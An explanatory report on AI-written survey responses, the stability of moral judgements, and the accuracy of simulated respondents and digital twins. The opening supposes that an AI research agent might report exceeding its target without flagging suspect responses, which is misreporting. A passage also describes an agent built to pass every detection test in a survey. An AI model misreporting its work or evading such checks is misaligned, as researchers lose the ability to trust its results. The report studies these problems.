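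Surveys that anyone can join through a public link may get a much larger share of AI-written answers than panels do. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that its organisers advertised on social media and through professional groups in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, most of which they suspected an AI had written. An AI research agent that recruited through advertisements could have the same problem, and might report that it had exceeded its target without flagging the suspect responses.

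Today's rates of AI-written answers may not last, because agents can complete surveys cheaply. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agent set-ups complete a survey. The most expensive cost $1.81 per survey, and three ran on the researchers' own computer for only the cost of electricity. Avoiding detection can still be expensive. Zhang and colleagues invited an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that would pass them. None of the tests caught it, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. A fraudster would lose money at that price, but a political campaign could buy 52 such answers for $324 if it could get the accounts into the sample.

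### When the flagged answers may be sincere

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. Participants on Mechanical Turk rated the practice much more acceptable than people tested in person did, and removing the flagged responses closed most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI answers had inflated the ratings.

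Some of the flagged ratings may be honest opinions, since people who use AI to complete surveys probably do think doing so is more acceptable than other people do. If so, deleting those ratings would remove one side of a moral disagreement. On most topics the flagged answers have no such connection with the question, but a study of attitudes to AI should report its results with and without the flagged answers.

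### What the remedies cost

Asking participants not to use AI is free and may reduce how many do. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants of using AI when they weren't asked not to, and none when they were, though with 50 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

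Detection tests remove people as well as agents. If 10 of a panel's 1,000 respondents are agents, tests that catch every agent but wrongly flag 2.4% of people would exclude 10 agents and about 24 people. Harder puzzles would wrongly exclude more people, and Westwood warns that they could shut out those with less education or whose first language isn't English. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing software that examines only the text easily spots simple chatbot use but does little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person.

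Identity checks make it harder to run many accounts. CloudResearch asks members of its Connect panel for a government ID and a matching selfie, but acknowledges that stolen identities and compromised accounts remain possible. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman says he found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers on Facebook. Someone with a valid ID can also have a chatbot answer the questions.

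Checking names and addresses can also drive honest people away. In Mercer's opt-in survey, 49% of respondents agreed to give theirs, and 73% of those matched a voter record. That left 36% of the sample, so a researcher would have to survey about 2,800 people to get 1,000 matches. For a study of moral judgement, the refusals are a bigger worry than the expense, because people with unpopular opinions have the most reason to stay anonymous.

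Recruitment by post deals with the problem earlier. If researchers draw addresses at random and send each household a single-use code, a person with a hundred agents can still submit at most one response. Mercer writes that samples recruited offline in this way are generally immune to bogus respondents. A recipient can still ask a chatbot what to say, but has less reason to, since one survey can't provide a living. However, letters take weeks, many people never reply, and each interview costs far more than one from an opt-in panel. AI-run studies then lose much of the speed and low cost that make them attractive.

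Supervised sessions give the strongest assurance that participants answer for themselves rather than using AI. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes concerns about AI respondents as "virtually nonexistent" in face-to-face surveys. But supervision requires someone to travel or rent a room, and having another person present may bring back the embarrassment that an AI interviewer was supposed to reduce. One compromise is a supervisor who can see the participant but not the screen.

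A project that can't afford to supervise everyone could supervise a random part of its sample and compare those answers with the rest. With 200 people supervised and 2,000 unsupervised, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. The comparison would detect contamination on the scale found on Mechanical Turk, but not the 2-point error in the example, where 5% of answers were artificial.

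## Moral questions asked again, reworded or with other options

Even if real people wrote every answer in a study, they might answer differently a week later. Someone who calls factory farming wrong on Monday and acceptable on Thursday, without having learned anything new, may have no settled judgement for researchers to find. Researchers can test for this by asking people the same moral question several times and by changing its wording, its position among the questions or the answer options.

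### Who should get the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people on Prolific which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The patients swapped sides and the features changed order to make participants less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

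The researchers chose three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. They measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most common answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80%.

| Pair | Choices that went to the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
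| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs. On the hard ones, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial pairs across both studies, but the detailed results range only from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

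Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the most evenly split pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Careless answers would probably have been quick. The website also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes can have been misclicks.

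The samples were small. The larger study recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions, and the smaller one analysed 19 of 30. People who return for ten sessions may also be more conscientious than most, in which case the true rate of wavering is higher.

### Why close calls waver

Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores. The model gives each person a weight for every feature. A patient's score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the person is to choose each patient:

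ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

Suppose a participant gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependant. Patient A would gain 20 years and has one dependant, so A's score is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependants, for a score of 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. The gap is 0.5, and the chance that the participant chooses A is

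1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

She would therefore choose B 38% of the time, even though her weights never change. If patient A scored four points more than B, she would choose A 98% of the time.

The results fit this account. On the hard pairs, people answered more consistently when their own weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). How many features the patients differed on mattered much less. One easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time.

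This creates a problem for anyone training an AI system on such choices, because people's answers are least steady on the close calls, which are the informative pairs. Easy pairs reveal little about a person's weights, since almost any sensible weights would produce the same answer.

The model also assumes that every patient can be given a single score, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. In its simple form, it assumes that each feature contributes to the score independently of the others, but a person might care about past drinking only when the patient has no children.

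### What 86% stability means for a study that asks once

Most studies ask each question once. If a person gives her usual answer with probability 0.86, two sittings agree when she gives the usual answer both times or the unusual answer both times:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 ≈ 0.76

14% of answers depart from a person's usual answer, so about 24% of people would answer differently if asked again.

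| Gap between the scores | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient | Chance that two sittings agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

The estimate that two sittings agree 76% of the time assumes that all participants were equally stable, which they weren't. If half of them always gave their usual answer and the other half gave it 72% of the time, average stability would still be 86%, but two sittings would agree 80% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found a similar spread, so 80% is probably more accurate.

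Stability figures are also inflated when a question is asked only a few times. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have an expected stability of 59% over 20 presentations and 66% over six, because chance usually gives one answer a small lead.

### Changing weights or random answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people and eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. People were again least consistent on close calls. This time the researchers estimated people's weights only from pairs that didn't repeat, so the link between close calls and inconsistency can't come from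 using the same answers to measure both.

They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether people's weights were changing. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). About 150 people had both unsteady answers and unsteady models, and a similar number were steady on both.

The unsteady group's choices were harder to predict. AI models each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points.

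Much of this gap is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, even a perfect model of their views will mispredict 14% of their answers. A high error rate therefore doesn't prove that the AI has learned the wrong values. Growing error is more informative, because constant noise would cause the same error in every later session. For people unsteady on both measures, the error grew with distance from the training answers in three of four tests. Either their weights drifted or their answers became more random as they got tired of the task.

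Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to the same person's answers on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 74% for models fitted to different people. Participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, though some of the disagreement comes from the modelling. Even for invented participants who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 88% of the time. Agreement would be lower still for a real person who has fixed weights but wavers on close calls.

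### Dilemmas about sacrificing one to save five

Choosing between kidney patients might be unusually hard. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody can save five people by causing the death of one. The 288 participants, nearly all British, rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. About a week later they rated the dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed.

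About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points on the scale. But 46% of people never reversed on the six dilemmas, and most of the others did so on only one or two.

This 14% measures switches between two sittings, so it is not comparable with the 14% in the kidney study. The comparable figure for the hard kidney pairs is 20% to 24%, so answers to the dilemmas were somewhat steadier.

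Ratings in the two weeks correlated at 0.66 on average, which limits a single dilemma's correlation with behaviour to 0.81, the square root of 0.66. Dilemmas don't seem unusual in their stability. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with two questionnaires about moral views and found that all three were similarly stable.

### When noise cancels out

Wavering harms an opinion poll less than these figures might suggest, because one person's slip towards "wrong" can offset another's towards "acceptable". But the two kinds of slip are equally common, and so cancel out, only if opinion is evenly divided. The formula for an AI coder's mistakes also works here, with response stability in place of both sensitivity and specificity. If everyone's stability is 86%, a poll will report these shares on average.

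| Usual answer is "wrong" | Share the poll reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 64.4% |
| 90% | 78.8% |

Noise pulls every result towards 50%. The table probably overstates this effect near 0% and 100%, since people in the kidney study gave very consistent answers when asked again about questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

Inconsistent answers pull reported shares toward 50%, which researchers can correct for by asking some participants again. If 76% of them give the same answer twice, stability, the chance that an answer matches the participant's true view, is about 86%. A reported share of 64.4% then implies a true share of (0.644 − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14) = 70%.

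The correction fails if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 55% of people usually favour patient B but choose B only 80% of the time, while the other 45% usually favour A and choose A 95% of the time. A would then receive 0.45 × 95% + 0.55 × 20% ≈ 54% of the choices, although most people usually prefer B. Like coding errors, wavering can create false differences between two countries if it is more common in one of them.

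Averaging many people's answers doesn't reduce noise from an influence that acts on everyone in the same way, such as a television documentary about a chicken farm shown the day before the survey. Averaging over the public also doesn't help an AI tool that is supposed to follow one doctor's judgement. That doctor would have to answer more than once, and the tool would use the average. If a single sitting has a reliability of 0.66, the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements gives about 0.80 for two sittings and 0.85 for three.

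To estimate what percentage of the public holds a view, a researcher who can afford 1,000 interviews should talk to 1,000 people once rather than 500 people twice. The exception is a small group interviewed again to measure how stable their answers are.

### Two options or three

A person can give the same answer every time without it reflecting her view, if the answer she wants isn't among the options. The best-known example comes from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. In each session, visitors saw 13 unavoidable accidents and chose which of two groups would die in each. The program varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

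*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories, using conjoint analysis to separate the nine factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters survived 49 percentage points more often than old ones, or roughly 75% of the time against 25%. Weaker preferences favoured women, fit people and people of high status. The countries formed three broad clusters. The preference for the young, for example, was weaker in the cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one made up largely of Latin American countries.

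Despite its size, the project couldn't measure whether visitors' answers were stable, because they almost never saw the same dilemma twice. The program drew nearly all the dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities. The visitors were also volunteers. Awad and colleagues point out that the differences between countries match known cultural differences, which is some evidence that the answers weren't arbitrary.

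Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors had no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. They recruited about 2,350 people in Britain and the United States and asked how driverless cars should treat various groups. A random half had two options, as on the website, and the other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who were also offered equal treatment chose it.

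In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two options mentioned killing, as in "kill children and save elderly people", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third would have sounded worse as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering version, in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 points on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. On the question about obeying the law, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were crossing legally.

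The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that some visitors could set after a session. Each slider showed how much one factor should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status. It was not the most common choice for age, and most people still favoured the young. By contrast, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally.

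So the website's results on sex and status are best read as showing whom people would save if they had to discriminate, but most people don't want cars to discriminate in these ways. The evidence on age is harder to interpret. The website's visitors were volunteers, and the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have anchored their answers. But Bigman and Gray's wording may have made equal treatment look more attractive than it is.

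Researchers studying factory farming face the same choice. If they offer only "wrong" and "acceptable" as answers, someone who thinks it depends on how the animals live has to pick one. She may pick the same one every time, which would make her response stability 100%, but the study would still have recorded her judgement incorrectly.

### Wording and order

In the classic experiment on wording, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% of people chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome.

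Most effects of this kind are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which researchers described the same moral case in positive or negative terms. When different people saw each description, their judgments differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the difference to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, that is roughly 10 percentage points, enough to turn a minority into a majority.

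An average difference doesn't show how many people the wording affects. If 60% call an act wrong under one description and 50% under another, 10% of people might change their answer, or 25% might change in one direction and 15% in the other. To find out, researchers have to show both descriptions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

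Philosophers disagree about how much framing effects matter. The philosopher May argues that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly, according to *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019). McDonald and colleagues think his estimates are too low and that even effects of that size would be a problem. May's view is only partly reassuring for a survey, because a 10-point shift can come from a minority of respondents and still change the main result.

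The order of moral questions also affects answers, even those of experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people, and found order effects of similar size in both groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects. An AI interviewer that simply tells people to think carefully may therefore not get steadier judgements.

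In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people in which changing the type of question could reverse which of two acts people judged more moral. Shoppers show similar reversals in their preferences between products.

With a questionnaire, researchers can randomise the wording and order of the questions and report how much the answers change. An AI interviewer makes this harder because it bases its follow-up questions on people's answers. It might ask critics of factory farming about cages before food prices, and defenders about food prices before cages. Any order effect would then differ between the two groups, and the researchers couldn't separate it from a real difference of opinion. They can avoid this by asking the main moral questions in random order before any follow-ups.

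### Noise to average away, or reflection to respect

Suppose a woman calls factory farming acceptable in March and wrong in April. If the change is noise, researchers should average her answers. If she thought about it and changed her mind, her April answer should replace the earlier one, because an average would represent a view she never held.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited people back for a third week to test whether reasons explained the changes in their study, and 241 gave usable answers. Only about 19% of reversals came from people who said thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking didn't predict who would reverse. People who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again the next week, though a change based on reasons should last. The researchers concluded that most changes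 were not due to reasons.

The third-week result is less decisive than it sounds. If people said "should" with a fixed probability p every week, and "should not" otherwise, half of those who had just switched would have moved to "should not" and would switch back with probability p. The other half would have moved to "should" and would switch back with probability 1 − p. On average, half would switch back, whatever p is. If all changes were lasting, the share would be close to zero. The published odds, combined with an overall reversal rate of 12% in the third week, suggest that very roughly a third of those who had switched then switched back. That suggests a lot of noise, but a good many changes could still have lasted at least a week.

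Keswani and colleagues also found that the participants in the kidney study with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system should learn from their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case it should learn from their later ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, and also need to collect people's reasons.

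A third possibility is indifference. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, someone who thinks two patients have an equal claim can pick patient A one day and patient B the next without being inconsistent. The choice still matters to the patients, so an AI tool that helps allocate kidneys should record a tie rather than a weak preference for whichever patient the person picked.

A sensible default is to treat a changed answer as noise unless it lasts until a third session or the person can explain it. Explanations also need some caution, because some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma when their ratings hadn't changed.

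### What an AI interviewer could add

AI interviewers are well suited to collecting people's reasons, and a second or third interview costs little beyond the participant's payment. But no published study seems to have used an AI interviewer to measure how stable people's moral judgements are.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes the closest design. Participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model, and two weeks after that everyone judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers had programmed the models with a moral outlook to test whether they could influence people, so the study measures persuasion. The same schedule could measure how stable people's judgments are if a neutral interviewer replaced the models.

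The interviewer should ask the question again and record the new answer before mentioning the earlier one. If it opens the second visit with "Last month you said factory farming was acceptable", many people will repeat themselves to seem consistent. Once it has the new answer, it should show both answers and ask about any difference. People could say that they had misread the question, found it a close call, changed their mind or didn't know why the answers differed. Asking only "What changed your mind?" would invite people to invent a reason.

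Giving reasons may affect people's next answer, by committing them to their position or leading them to abandon it. Austin and colleagues' participants, for example, changed their answers more often after talking to an AI. Researchers should therefore have a random group fill in a plain form at every visit instead of being interviewed. If 85% of that group give the same answer twice, compared with 92% of the people who were interviewed, the interviews have made people more consistent. To tell whether the interviews also helped people work out what they think, researchers could ask everyone the question again some months later, reworded.

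## Simulated respondents compared with real ones

Interviewing the same people again months later is slow, and some drop out. A simulated respondent can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, but its answers are useful for studying values only if they match what real people would have said.

### How researchers make a simulated respondent

The simplest method uses only demographics. A program sends a language model a description such as "a 61-year-old woman in rural Texas who votes Republican", followed by a survey question and its answer options. It repeats this for hundreds of descriptions that together resemble the population. Some researchers have the model pick one answer per description. Others record the probability it gives each option, say 70% for "wrong" and 30% for "acceptable", and average these probabilities across descriptions.

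A digital twin imitates a particular person. Researchers give a model that person's past survey answers, sometimes hundreds of them, and then ask it a new question. They can also interview the person at length and use the transcript, which includes reasons and experiences as well as opinions.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated American voters invented biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then worked through questions about turnout and candidates in stages, as psychologists think people do.

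### The case for simulation

Simulation is cheap and fast. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer. In its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, StatSocial, which sells digital twins, advertises results in under two hours with an average error of 3.3 percentage points. The advertised error is lower than the 5.8-point average for the opt-in samples Pew tested in 2021, but StatSocial chose which tests to advertise.

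Independent researchers have also had good results. Argyle and colleagues gave a model descriptions of real participants in US election surveys, and it correctly predicted about 90% of their votes. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found that in Chile, simulated answers matched human ones closely on questions about trust, but less well on some others.

Pilot testing is the safest use of simulated respondents. A researcher could give them 50 wordings of a question about factory farming and drop the wordings that produce confused answers. She could also try out distressing dilemmas without upsetting anyone. Mistakes at this stage do limited harm because real people answer the final version.

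Simulated answers do more harm when readers take them for real ones. The news site Axios reported findings from a company called Aaru as the views of American adults, then added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, according to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A model that reproduces an old poll may have been trained on its results. The best tests therefore use questions whose answers had not been published when the model was trained. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has run several such tests. It has an interest in simulation failing, but it publishes both favourable and unfavourable results.

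Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS against real polls.

| Comparison | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Worst result on newer or less prominent questions | 12.8 |
| Overall results, on average | 6.6 |
| Results for Democrats, on average | 13.8 |
| Results for Republicans, on average | 11.7 |
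| Results for independents, on average | 10.4 |

Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, so a model has many published results to draw on. Researchers studying values are more likely to ask something new, such as whether it is wrong to delete an AI companion that a child has grown attached to.

Simulating more people hardly improves accuracy. Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the error of THESEUS only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of research on the method, reports that in one study about 200 simulated respondents were enough for a stable estimate. Beyond that point, nearly all the remaining error is bias from the model. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't improve THESEUS either, and some made it worse.

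The choice of model can matter a great deal, though. In an earlier test, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* found average errors of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Without human data for comparison, a researcher can't tell how large her model's error is.

Simulations also did poorly on questions about products. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* found an average error of 19.8 points. Simulated consumers reported drinking far more coffee and buying more well-known brands than real ones did. Adding data on people's related behaviour reduced some of the errors. Simulations can also miss an answer entirely. In Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, 25% of real respondents said they deliberately take breaks from their devices daily, but no simulated ones did.

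### Pew's tests of September 2026

Pew Research Center built digital twins by giving AI models profiles of survey respondents, and compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. The tests covered more than one model and included questions about current events and factual knowledge. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

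Pew also has a stake in the answer. Deane (2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*) says that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion and relies for its US polls on a panel of about 10,000 randomly selected adults.

The twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Both errors could arise if a model gives each person the most likely answer for someone of that description. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans think factory farming is wrong. A model that nearly always picks the likelier answer might report 95% and 10%. If the two parties are the same size, the real and simulated totals would both be 52.5%, so checking only the total would not reveal the error. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the parties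 were sharply divided and that few Republicans objected to factory farming.

Verasight found the opposite pattern, with THESEUS pulling every group towards an even split. This could happen if, for example, a model gives both options a probability near 50%. So researchers can't correct for the problem by assuming that simulations always exaggerate group differences, or always understate them.

### Fourteen Senate races

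Forecasting an election tests simulated respondents against a result that can't be in the model's training data. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states. They drew the voters' characteristics from a population model matched to the 2024 election result and to Pew's 2026 figures on party support. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each simulated voter was to support each candidate. The researchers fixed their forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

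| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the gap between the parties, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average overstatement of the Republicans' position, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did better, but not by much. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so we can subtract the average lean towards the Republicans, which leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.2 for the polls. The simulation therefore predicted which states were more Democratic than others nearly as well as the polls did, but it was worse at predicting how Democratic the country was overall. With only 14 races and preliminary results, the difference between 5.2 and 6.0 could easily be due to chance.

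The simulation also depended on human data. It used data from the previous election and Pew's surveys, and GPT-6-sol had presumably learned from many earlier polls. The simulation got the direction of most differences between demographic groups right but understated their size, and it was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

The simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues leaned the other way. It put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers described this 10-point gap as a leftward bias, but some of it may be polling error, since the Senate polling averages were 3.8 points too favourable to the Republicans. One simulation of the 2026 elections overstated the Republicans' position and another seems to have overstated the Democrats', so it is hard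 to know in advance which way a simulated survey of moral opinion would lean.

### Moral judgements and the correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 morally judge 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings.

As with purchase intentions, a high correlation doesn't mean that the levels are right. The following figures are invented.

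| Act | People who call it wrong | Simulated respondents who call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing a dog for fun | 98% | 100% |
| Lying to get a refund | 80% | 95% |
| Factory farming | 45% | 65% |
| Eating meat | 25% | 40% |
| Wearing odd socks | 1% | 2% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.98, although the simulation gets the majority view on factory farming wrong. A high correlation is easier to get when the list includes acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture, and acts that almost nobody minds, such as wearing odd socks. A model that can tell these apart will do well on such a list, even if it predicts people's answers to disputed questions poorly.

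Averages also hide disagreement. An average of 4 on a seven-point scale could mean that everyone chose 4, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7. Peter Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran GPT-3.5 many times on questions from published psychology experiments. It answered some of them, including ones about moral philosophy, almost the same way every time, as if there were a correct answer. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, likewise found that ChatGPT's simulated Americans varied much less than real ones in how warmly they felt towards social groups. The researchers also used the simulated answers to estimate how these feelings depend on characteristics such as age and party, and 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on human answers. Models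 have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, but the nearly universal answers in Pew's tests suggest that the problem remains.

Another possible explanation for the correlation is that the models reproduced ratings from their training data, since some of the scenarios had been in published papers for years. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of weakness by making small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. An example would be changing "he kept the hens in a cage" to "he kept the hens out of a cage". People changed their ratings to fit the new meaning much more than the models did. This was true even of Centaur, which researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. The models also disagreed with one another about the new scenarios. These results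 don't prove that the models had memorised the originals, since they may have given too little weight to the changed word, but either fault would make them unreliable on new moral questions.

### Simulations built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study of attitudes.

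The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. Their two sets of answers agreed about 81% of the time. The simulations matched the first set about 69% of the time, which gives a score of

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

The researchers reported that the simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is a fairer measure than raw accuracy, because a simulation shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict answers that people give on impulse. But readers can easily mistake 85% for the share of answers that the simulations got right.

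A simulation can also score well without using any information about individuals. Suppose 70% of people call factory farming wrong, and people repeat their own answer 85% of the time. A program that always prints "wrong" would score 0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 82%. The score can also exceed 100%. At the 86% response stability found for difficult kidney cases, two sittings agree about 76% of the time, so a simulation that always gave each person's usual answer would score 0.86 / 0.76 ≈ 113%.

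The value of the interviews is clearer from a comparison with simulations given only demographic information, which scored about 71%. Two hours of conversation improved the score by roughly 14 points. But the interviews did not clearly improve the simulations in economic games, where participants decided how to divide money. This is a reason for caution in research on values, because such games come closer than a questionnaire to showing what people will give up for others.

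### Later studies of digital twins

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building digital twins, containing more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the dataset's creators reported that the twins matched people's answers to questions they hadn't seen 72% of the time, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again.

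*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* then tested such twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was about 0.2, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than a model given no personal information. Their errors included relying on stereotypes and reasoning more rationally than the people they were copying.

An accuracy of 72% and a correlation of 0.2 are compatible because they measure different things. A digital twin can be accurate by giving the common answer, but a high correlation requires predicting who departs from that answer. This second ability is essential for a study of values, because a twin of the one farmer in a village who thinks factory farming is wrong is useless if it answers like her neighbours. In September 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported that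 digital twins still did not reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

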